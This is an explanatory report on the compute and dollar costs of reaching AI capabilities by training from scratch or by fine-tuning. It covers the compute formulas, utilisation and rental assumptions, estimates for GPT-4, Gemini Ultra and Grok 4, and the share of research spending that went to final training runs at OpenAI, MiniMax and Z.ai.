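# What it costs to reach an AI capability by training from scratch or by fine-tuning

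## The two routes and how a training run is priced

An AI developer who wants a model with a particular ability can get it in two ways. Training from scratch means building a new model from random starting values. Adaptation means further training an existing model, often one that anyone can download. Fine-tuning is the best-known form of adaptation. Forecasters estimate the computing power and money each route takes to judge who could build such a model, and when. The amount of money matters because few organisations can spend a hundred million dollars on a model, while a great many people can spend a few hundred.

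The ability under study is called a capability threshold, which is a stated level of performance that a model either reaches or does not. It may be a benchmark score, such as 80% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, or the general standard of a named model, as when a forecaster asks what it would take to match GPT-4. Developers also write thresholds into their safety policies, such as the point at which a model would give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. These thresholds all describe what a model can do, whereas the compute thresholds in some laws use the size of the training run as a stand-in for capability.

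The cost of reaching a threshold can differ greatly between the two routes, as it does on GSM8K. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that a model once needed about 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to score 80%. Fine-tuning on good synthetic problems later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute of its original training. That is still short of 80%, and small models appear to be less flexible across subjects than larger ones. Fine-tuning may therefore be a cheap way to reach a threshold defined by a single test score, but not one defined by broad ability.

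The cheapest route can change from one test question to the next. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) priced three ways of raising a four-billion-parameter model's chance of answering individual benchmark questions correctly. Fine-tuning on worked examples was cheapest for half of the questions, reinforcement learning (practice with automatic marking) for a third, and more pretraining for 14%. These estimates are rough because they come from straight lines fitted through a handful of versions of one small model, only three of them for pretraining.

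### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a broad mass of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI trained its 32-billion-parameter model of the same name on 5.5 trillion tokens this way. The developers then ran two shorter stages, which they count as part of pretraining. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and similar material, and an extension to long documents used another 100 billion.

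Training that follows pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to a smaller, chosen set of prompts. In preference tuning, it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use these methods both to finish a new model and to adapt someone else's. Cost estimates for the two uses differ because a developer who adapts someone else's model didn't pay for its pretraining.

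An outsider can also resume a model's pretraining on new material, which is called continued pretraining. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, using 784 million tokens of text, much of it in Cantonese or about Hong Kong. Comparable projects for other Asian languages used far more, between 35 billion and 200 billion tokens.

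Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. These outputs may be finished answers or the stronger model's probabilities for each possible next token.

All these forms of adaptation start from a base model, and an outsider can normally train one freely only if it is an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download. Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation avoids this by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones, as Xia, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding the Performance and Estimating the Cost of LLM Fine-Tuning*. The saving is mostly in memory, because a frozen parameter still takes part in most of the arithmetic. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for a frozen parameter and six for a trained one.

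The cost calculation depends heavily on whether a model is dense or mixture-of-experts. A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token.

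### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. There are two common ways of counting it. The first works from the model and its data:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. The formula omits the computation for attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. That computation grows with the length of the text, but omitting it hardly matters for documents of ordinary length. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula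 and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second that a chip can perform, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the training run achieves, typically 20% to 60% for language models. Halving the number of bits per value roughly doubles peak speed, so an estimator must use the figure for the numerical format the developer trained in.

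Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. That is small when training runs differ from one another by factors of ten or a thousand, but it is enough to turn a $5 million estimate into a $7 million one.

Two recent models suggest where a gap of this size can come from. Olmo 3's 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens give 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the first formula. Ettinger and colleagues report that the run took about 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, with 41% utilisation. Those figures give 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.35 times as much. Most of the excess is downtime, because the 41% describes the run at full speed while the days include crashes and restarts. At the reported rate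 of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the work needed only about 80% of the chip-hours used.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) allows the same check and also states the downtime. It gives 23.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula yields 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using Beam's total parameters instead of its active ones would inflate this figure by a factor of 21. For the hardware count, 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ran for 21.9 days at an average utilisation of 18%. That comes to 4.71 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is again too high, at about 1.4 times the first estimate. But only 77% of the elapsed time went on steps that were kept in the finished model. Adjusting for this reduces the hardware count to 3.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 9% of the first estimate.

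### From compute to dollars

To price a run, an estimator works out how many chip-hours the compute would fill and multiplies by the rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use this conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For example, pretraining a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100, or its export version the H800, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a common 16-bit format. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run takes 2.4 million chip-hours and costs $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour.

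Suppose somebody publishes this model and a second developer fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, a sizeable specialist collection. Only the token count changes, so the compute is 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes 154 chip-hours and costs roughly $300. The 15,600-fold gap between the two prices comes entirely from the ratio of tokens.

Some fine-tuning runs are larger. Erben and colleagues used Meta's disclosures about Llama 3 405B to estimate that its supervised fine-tuning took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the compute used for pretraining. They call this an educated guess. At the prices in the example, that much compute would cost about $560,000.

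Utilisation is the input that outsiders know least about, and cost moves in inverse proportion to it:

| Utilisation | Pretraining, chip-hours | Pretraining, cost | Fine-tuning, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 million | $2.8 million | $180 |
| 35% | 2.4 million | $4.8 million | $308 |
| 20% | 4.2 million | $8.4 million | $539 |
| 15% | 5.6 million | $11.2 million | $719 |

For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on H800s, Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the estimated cost of the same pretraining run varies from $3.6 million to $16.8 million. Unless the developer has published its chip-hours, a single dollar figure from this formula is best read as the middle of a range that wide.

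A run with low utilisation can still be fast if its chip is fast. Beam's 21% utilisation at full speed was on a newer and much faster chip, and works out at more operations per second than Olmo 3's 41% on an H100. A cost estimate therefore has to use the peak speed, utilisation and rent of the same chip.

Small fine-tuning jobs that process only one or two examples at a time leave much of a chip's capacity idle. Xia and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, on a single mid-range chip. Increasing the batch size from one example to two made training 1.9 times faster, and increasing it to eight made it 4.8 times faster. Their cost model therefore first estimates the largest batch that fits in the chip's memory, then the number of examples processed per second, and then the cost of the run.

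### Why reinforcement learning costs more per operation

In reinforcement learning, the model first generates a number of attempts at each problem, called rollouts. A checker scores the rollouts, and the training step then runs over their text. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* gives a compact count for this process.

training compute = 2 × parameters × generated tokens + 6 × parameters × trained tokens

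Generating a token takes two operations per parameter because it needs only a forward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds another forward pass, in which a fixed reference model processes each rollout. A token that the model both generates and learns from therefore takes eight operations per parameter, or ten with the reference model, compared with six in ordinary training.

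That increase is modest. A larger one comes from chips generating text far less efficiently than they train on it. In training, a chip processes all the tokens of a document at once and is limited by how fast it can calculate. In generation, each new token depends on the ones before it, and the chip must load the model's weights from memory again at every step. Loading the weights takes longer than the calculations, so the arithmetic units are often idle. Developers generate many answers at once so that each load serves all of them, but answers differ in length, and after the short ones finish, the few that remain use little of the chip's capacity.

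Estimates of the loss vary with the set-up. *TIDE* (2026) examined one configuration in which generation ran at 84% of the best achievable speed, wasting 8.4% of all the chip-hours in the run. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that in its tests with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the last few long answers took 30–80% of generation time, with at most one answer in progress for every two chips on average. These figures do not contradict each other, because the first measures time lost against an ideal schedule and the second measures how long the last answers took.

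Haupt and colleagues assume 40% utilisation for training steps and 20% for generation, so generation, a quarter of the operations, accounts for about 40% of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate lower utilisation for reinforcement learning as a whole, but give two different ranges, 5–20% in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the example, generating and training on one billion tokens without a reference model would cost about $720 to $2,900 using the first range and $1,400 to $14,000 using the second. Supervised fine-tuning on the same number of tokens cost $300.

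Developers also tend to run a lot of reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues report that in the Cantonese project, reinforcement learning on the two models took 1,697 chip-hours, while supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning together took 283. Continued pretraining took another 302 hours on Google's TPU chips. The pattern holds at a scale thousands of times larger. Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips for some four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, with roughly four or five chips generating answers for every one that trained. That is around 7 million chip-hours, against 3.2 million for Beam's pretraining, so the old assumption that pretraining makes up nearly all of the bill does not hold for a model like this one.

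### What belongs in the total

The dollar formula prices one successful run. Six cost lines are needed for a full account of any model, by either route.

- The final training run: the run or runs that directly produce the released model. This is the line that the formula estimates, and the one that most published figures refer to.
- Experiments and failed runs: trials at small scale, settings that did not work, models that nobody released. For supervised fine-tuning alone, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. At $2 an hour that is about $74,000 of compute to find one good setting.
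- Data and training environments: text that a developer buys, cleans or generates, and the simulated workplaces in which a model practises. Beam's practice tasks ran on a fleet of more than 20 computer clusters, spread over two cloud companies.
- Staff: the researchers who choose the recipe and the engineers who keep it running. Beam's 22 days of pretraining needed 103 recoveries from interruptions, with people on call in shifts.
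- Access to hardware: the price of owning chips or of securing enough of them at once, as distinct from the hourly rent.
- The base model: what it cost somebody to make the model from which an adaptation starts. In training from scratch this line is zero.

Data can easily cost more than compute in a small adaptation. Haupt and colleagues price synthetic data at $2.40 per million tokens, which is what a cloud service would charge a developer to generate it with Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, the one billion tokens in the example would cost $2,400, eight times as much as training on them.

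The two routes differ more in hardware access than in cost. The pretraining run in the example would need 2,048 chips for 49 days, linked by fast connections, and few cloud providers can offer that at short notice. The same run would take 34 years on a single server with eight chips. The fine-tuning run would take 19 hours on that server, if the model fits in its memory. A mixture-of-experts model must fit in full, because all the experts have to be loaded even though few are active at once.

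The estimated cost of Olmo 3 depends on which expenses are counted. The dollar formula, at 41% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, puts its pretraining at about $1.4 million. Ettinger and colleagues report $2.75 million because they count all 56 days for which 1,024 chips were reserved, including crashes, sweeps over settings, evaluation and post-training. Their figure excludes staff, data and the earlier work of developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

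### Marginal cost and full cost

Whether to include the base model and other people's experiments depends on the question. Marginal cost is what a new actor must still spend, given the models and knowledge already available to it. It is useful for judging who could reach a threshold from here. The developer in the example who downloads the 32-billion-parameter model has a marginal compute cost of $300, and the $4.8 million is irrelevant because somebody else has already spent it. Full cost is everything anyone spent to make the resulting model possible. It measures what the capability took to create, and gives a better idea of who could reach a threshold first, when there is no suitable model to download.

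The distinction also applies to training from scratch. A company that builds its own model after others have found what works can skip many of their experiments. Denain and Wu point out that if most spending goes on exploration, such a company could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. They looked for this effect in the accounts of three companies and found the evidence inconclusive.

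Marginal cost depends on which models have already been published. Before the 32-billion-parameter model appears online, an outsider who wants its abilities in a specialist form would have to spend millions of dollars. Publication cuts that to a few hundred dollars plus data and labour, unless the model is too weak for fine-tuning to bring it over the threshold. Full cost does not fall when a model is published, but adding full costs across products can count the same spending more than once. If ten groups adapt the same base model, the full cost of each product includes the $4.8 million, even though that money was spent only once.

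## GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra: the cost of a model built from scratch

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google announced Gemini Ultra that December. Neither company published what its model cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated both costs from outside the companies. Its figures are a common starting point for estimating the cost of frontier models, which are models trained with close to the most compute used at the time.

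The study began with a database of 796 notable AI models. Of these, 276 came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. The main results come from 41 of these 276, each of which ranked among the ten largest models by training compute when it was released. A separate dataset held 142 hardware prices, 52 for buying chips and 90 for renting them.

The study used three methods. The amortised method counts the value the hardware loses during training, plus electricity. The rental method prices the same chip-hours at a cloud company's rates. Both cover only the final training run. The development-cost method adds the compute for experiments and research staff pay.

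### The amortised method

A developer that owns its chips still has them when a run ends, but they are worth less because better chips have come onto the market. The amortised method estimates this loss in steps.

Cottier and colleagues start with the price of one chip. They multiply it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.23 to cover the network that links servers into a cluster. Nvidia's A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Using the server factor of 1.66 that they calculated for that chip, its full price as part of a cluster was about $30,600.

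Next comes the value of the hardware on the day training starts. The study assumes that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve on them, which works out at about 28% a year. The run then pays for its share of the continuing loss:

amortised cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss before compounding. The electricity cost is calculated separately, as chip-hours times the power drawn by each chip and its share of the server, times the price of electricity, plus 10–25% for cooling and distribution.

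The formula can be applied to BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that a research collaboration trained in 2022. Its final run took 1.16 million A100-hours and began about 1.6 years after the chip reached buyers. By then, $30,600 of hardware was worth about $18,400. The formula gives a cost of $0.68 per chip-hour, or about $790,000 for the run before electricity. Cottier and colleagues put the total at $0.8 million to $0.9 million.

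This method puts the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million and that of Gemini Ultra at $30 million. These were the two most expensive training runs publicly announced at the time of the study. For a model trained on Nvidia's chips, the true amortised cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, which for GPT-4 means roughly $12 million to $160 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of chip-hours.

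The cost estimate for Gemini Ultra is even less reliable, because Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, which it has never sold. The study therefore estimated both the manufacturing cost of each type of TPU and the price of a chip with equal performance. For the TPU v4, these were $2,203 and $12,119, and the study used their geometric mean of $5,176. A company that had to buy comparable chips would pay close to the higher figure. The $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra is therefore a cost to Google, and another developer could not have done the same training run for that price.

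Across the 41 models, the amortised cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Changing the assumptions about training dates hardly affected the growth rate. Assuming that hardware loses value faster or slower shifted the average cost by 10–15% but did not change the growth rate. Excluding models trained on TPUs has a larger effect, raising growth to about a factor of three a year.

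### Cloud rental prices

The rental method uses historical prices in the dollar formula from the previous section. Cottier and colleagues matched each model to the cloud company its developer probably used, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and looked up the rental rate nearest the date when the developer would have secured the chips. They used the rate for a three-year commitment by default because quotes they requested from cloud companies showed that large customers pay well below the list price, and the three-year rate seemed closest to what a developer would pay.

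This method gives almost the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year (interval 2.1 to 3.1), but its cost estimates are about twice as high on average, because a rental price covers the owner's profit and idle time as well as the wear on the chips. The study therefore treats the amortised method as more suitable for frontier developers, most of which own their hardware or have private deals for it. For anyone else, the rental figure is closer to what they would pay. It is also easier to calculate, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it for the widely quoted cost of its V3 model.

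There are few real bills to compare with either method. Cottier and colleagues found two:

| Model | Amortised estimate | Rental estimate | Cost from the developers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | $0.8–0.9 million | $2.0 million | about $1.2 million |
| OPT-175B | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $1.98 million |

The study estimated BLOOM's figure in the last column by multiplying a €3 million grant by 37%, the final run's share of the project's energy use. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, the training log records a rate of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours. The amortised estimate is too low for both models, and for OPT-175B it is too low by 65%. Two models are not enough to correct the other estimates, but they suggest that $40 million for GPT-4 is more likely to be too low than too high.

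### The price of the cluster

The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortised cost of the training run. The difference is large because a single run uses up little of the hardware's useful life. At the study's depreciation rate, hardware loses about 3% of its value during a 33-day run, the median in the study's data, and about 9% during a 100-day run. The owner uses the remaining value to train later models or serve customers.

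Whether an actor can attempt the run at all depends on the acquisition cost. Someone with $40 million could buy only a twentieth of GPT-4's cluster, so the same training would take 20 times as long, years instead of months. The amortised cost is relevant to a company that already has the chips and is deciding whether to train the model or use them for something else.

Renting lets a developer avoid the purchase, but can still require very large commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Owners' costs have also grown. A typical one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion in upfront capital and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

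Getting enough power is a further obstacle, even though electricity is a small part of the cost. In the 2024 study, electricity averaged 9% of the amortised cost, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network. But Gemini Ultra's cluster needed about 35 megawatts of capacity, which a developer can't obtain at short notice, however cheap the electricity is.

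Acquisition cost is also the easiest of these quantities to estimate. The study estimates that its figures for clusters of Nvidia chips are accurate to within a factor of two, since they depend on the number and price of the chips but not on how long the run took.

### Experiments and failed attempts

The development-cost method took more work, so Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They first multiplied the compute of the final training run to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The multiplier had a median of 2.2 and a 90% range of 1.2 to 4. For GPT-4, this brings the hardware cost of the whole project to about $90 million.

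The multiplier rests on four pieces of evidence:

| Source of evidence | What it records | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Smaller versions took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP | at least 1.14 |
| BLOOM | Smaller models took 63% of the project's compute | about 2.7 |
| OPT-175B | Developers put the total at roughly twice the largest run | about 2 |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | One part experimentation to two parts training | at least 1.5 |

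GPT-3's figure is a minimum because it counts only the smaller versions described in OpenAI's paper and excludes failures. Meta's is also a minimum, since its "training" includes some tuning and retraining. The median of 2.2 is close to the figures for OPT-175B and BLOOM, which the study rates as the most reliable. The upper limit of 4 is based on a judgement that a developer might need several large trial runs before the real one, and nothing in the table supports it.

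None of this evidence comes from GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. OPT-175B is an especially doubtful guide to them because it copied a published model, while OpenAI and Google were training at a scale nobody had described, so their multipliers were probably higher. Later accounts also suggest this. Denain and Wu, for example, estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, although that spending includes research unrelated to any released model.

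### Staff

Outsiders can't see a developer's payroll, but they can count the names on its papers. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff cost by multiplying four quantities:

staff cost = contributors × share of full time × yearly pay × years of development

GPT-3's paper lists 25 contributors and GPT-4's lists 284. Few of these people would have worked on the model full time, so the study assumed that each spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on it, with a median of 20%.

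The pay figures came from two websites that collect industry salary data, one of them for Google's software engineers. Base salaries ranged from $140,000 to $160,000, plus 25–40% for taxes and benefits. Equity, meaning company shares given as pay, added between $35,000 and $490,000. The median total was $330,000 a year.

With the median values, GPT-4's 284 contributors are equivalent to about 57 full-time staff, who would cost $19 million for each year of the project. The project period runs from the first experiments to publication, and the staff count excludes operations and data-centre workers.

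The estimates of staff time and equity are both fragile. Companies choose whom to credit, and Google credited 941 people on Gemini. The study assigned the 428 listed simply as "contributors" a median of only 1% of full-time work each, yet reports that its total is probably still too high. Nobody could know in 2020 what a share in OpenAI would later be worth, so GPT-3's staff cost depends on whether one uses the share price at the time or a later one.

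The shares of total development cost for the four models fall within these ranges:

| Component | Share with equity | Share without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware, total | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| – AI chips | about 23–32% | about 30–38% |
| – other server parts | 15–22% | about 19–25% |
| – network between servers | 9–13% | about 12–14% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

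The entries marked "about" are calculated from the study's standard ratios, in which chips make up roughly half of a cluster's cost. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because it has a long contributor list and partly because Google's chips are cheap, which makes every other share larger. The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the number of contributors grew elevenfold and the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million.

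Staff make up a slightly lower share of spending in more recent accounts. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed finances when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's summary, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half. Staff costs, including stock-based pay, were 25% and 28% of combined spending on staff and research compute. These figures cover whole companies rather than single models and include staff who do no research, so the share for research staff alone would be lower.

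The published figures for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, and the difference is almost entirely in what they count:

| What the figure counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware wear and electricity, final run | $40 million |
| Cloud rental, final run | about $80 million, at the average ratio |
| Hardware wear, all of development | $90 million |
| Hardware, energy and staff, all of development | about $140–190 million |
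| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million |

The fourth row is $90 million divided by hardware's share of the total, 47–64%. It excludes training data, the data-centre building and loan interest, which the study could not estimate. All five figures are for reaching GPT-4's level first, with the chips and methods of 2022, and matching it today would cost less.

### Frontier runs in 2025 and 2026

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend to predict that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. That date is 3.8 years after GPT-4's release, and a cost that grows 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million reaches $1.1 billion in that time. The ends of the growth rate's confidence interval give $560 million and $2.3 billion, without allowing for error in the $40 million estimate.

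The best recent estimate for a single training run is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the median cost is $490 million, and calculating the cost from depreciation and electricity instead gives the same figure. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which cost $25 million to $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

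For this run, at least, the rental method no longer gives twice the amortised cost. But the two estimates are not independent, because both use the same figure of 246 million chip-hours. That figure is based on what is known about Grok 3's training and on xAI's often vague statements about how much it scaled up training for Grok 4. If the figure is off by a factor of two, both costs will be off by the same factor.

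Grok 4 came out 2.3 years after GPT-4. On the 2024 trend, a model released then would cost about $310 million. The estimate for Grok 4 is some 60% higher, which is well within the error range, and implies that costs grew about 2.9 times a year between the two models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year for training costs. Its other figures are consistent with this rate. The compute used by frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, and AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of 3.4 times a year. At 3.5 times a year from GPT-4, Grok 4 would have cost $740 million, and a run at the start of 2027 would cost $4.7 billion.

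Publicly known training costs have not kept up with either trend since Grok 4. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, after adjusting for inflation. Grok 4 had already reached about that level a year earlier. By July 2026, the 2024 trend would have produced an 18-fold increase over GPT-4, and growth of 3.5 times a year would have produced a 65-fold increase.

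Part of the reason is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest models (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). When neither a model's size nor its hardware is known, Epoch AI sometimes infers its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Such an estimate can't be used to estimate the cost of reaching a capability threshold, because it assumes the relation between compute and performance that the forecaster is trying to find.

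Estimates for 2026 are rough. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, puts the cost of each frontier training programme at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and the cost of each model at $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. It appears to take these numbers from a consultancy. If they are right, the first billion-dollar training run will come somewhat later than the 2024 study projected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

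AI developers have enough money for a billion-dollar training run. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, enough to pay for 20 training runs as expensive as Grok 4's. Much of that money goes to serving customers and to research, and nobody outside the company knows how much went into any one model. A billion-dollar run may well have happened already, but no public estimate shows one.

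Developers have also had reasons to spend the money elsewhere. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of compute for experiments to find better training methods before committing to a very large pretraining run. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Its $490 million cost is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum needed to reach the same level in 2025.

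## OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: experiments and failed runs

The estimate for GPT-4 multiplied the hardware cost of its final run by 2.2 to cover experiments and failed attempts, based on thin evidence from other models. Another way to measure this expense is to take a company's disclosed spending on research compute and subtract outsiders' estimate of what its released models cost to train, which leaves what it spent on everything else. Denain and Wu did this in March 2026 for OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

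Research compute here means the compute a company uses to develop models rather than to serve customers. It covers final training runs, trials at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and unreleased models. The totals don't list failed runs separately, so a multiplier based on them includes both failures and useful experiments.

### Where the figures come from

Epoch AI based its total for OpenAI on reports in The Information and The New York Times, whose reporters had seen documents prepared for investors in September 2024. The documents put OpenAI's spending for that year at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on serving customers, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over several years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading its research bill over two years, which makes the full bill $2 billion and the total for training and research $5 billion.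 The total would be $6 billion if the bill was spread over three years, and $4 billion if the $1 billion was the whole bill. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies themselves, in the accounts that accompanied their stock market listings in Hong Kong.

A company pays for a model's development months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models released in 2025. The lag matters most for OpenAI, which probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in February 2025. Comparing 2024 spending with 2024 releases would leave out that training run, the most expensive of the period.

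The final-run costs are estimates for all three companies. For most models, Denain and Wu took the training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula given earlier. They included post-training. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's compute only once.

They used a Monte Carlo simulation to see how much errors in the inputs could change the result, repeating the calculation 50,000 times. Each repetition drew random values for utilisation and rental price, and also for a model's training compute if the company had not disclosed enough to determine it. For pretraining utilisation and price, 80% of the values fell within the ranges given earlier. The spread of the 50,000 results gives the uncertainty range.

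In each repetition, all the models share the same utilisation and price, because Denain and Wu regard these as market conditions rather than features of a particular model. This widens the range, since with separate values an overestimate for one model would often cancel an underestimate for another.

### The results

Final runs accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending at each of the three companies. The multiplier in the last column is total research compute spending divided by spending on final runs.

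| Company | Research compute | Final runs | Share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

OpenAI's share depends heavily on the cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about $390 million, or four-fifths of the total for OpenAI's final runs. The low ends of all three ranges give a cost of $130 million and a share of about 4%, while the high ends give $1.2 billion and about 26%. Neither extreme is likely, but even at 26%, about three-quarters of the money would have gone to other work. Uncertainty about the research bill has a smaller effect, moving the share only to 8% or 12%.

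### MiniMax's video model

MiniMax's share also depends on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not disclose enough to estimate the model's training compute precisely, and Denain and Wu put the training cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider the median reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training models that earn more.

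Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), almost the same as Z.ai's, and its multiplier rises from 4.4 to 8.2. Adding back Hailuo 02 raises the share to about 16% if the model cost $5 million and about 48% if it cost $51 million. MiniMax's multiplier could therefore be as high as 6 or as low as 2, depending on the size of Hailuo 02, which outsiders can only guess.

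The 12.2% figure is too low for MiniMax's models other than Hailuo, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the research total. If the Hailuo models used a third of all research compute, in line with their share of revenue, the figure for the other models would be about 18%.

The video model may have cost less than the median. In August 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that text models were getting about four times the training resources of video models, according to the Chinese business news report *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (第一财经, 2026). If final runs had followed the same ratio in 2025, Hailuo would have cost only about $4 million and MiniMax's overall share would be 15%. But by the time Yan spoke, business customers had overtaken consumers as MiniMax's main source of revenue, so video may well have had a larger part of the budget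 in 2025.

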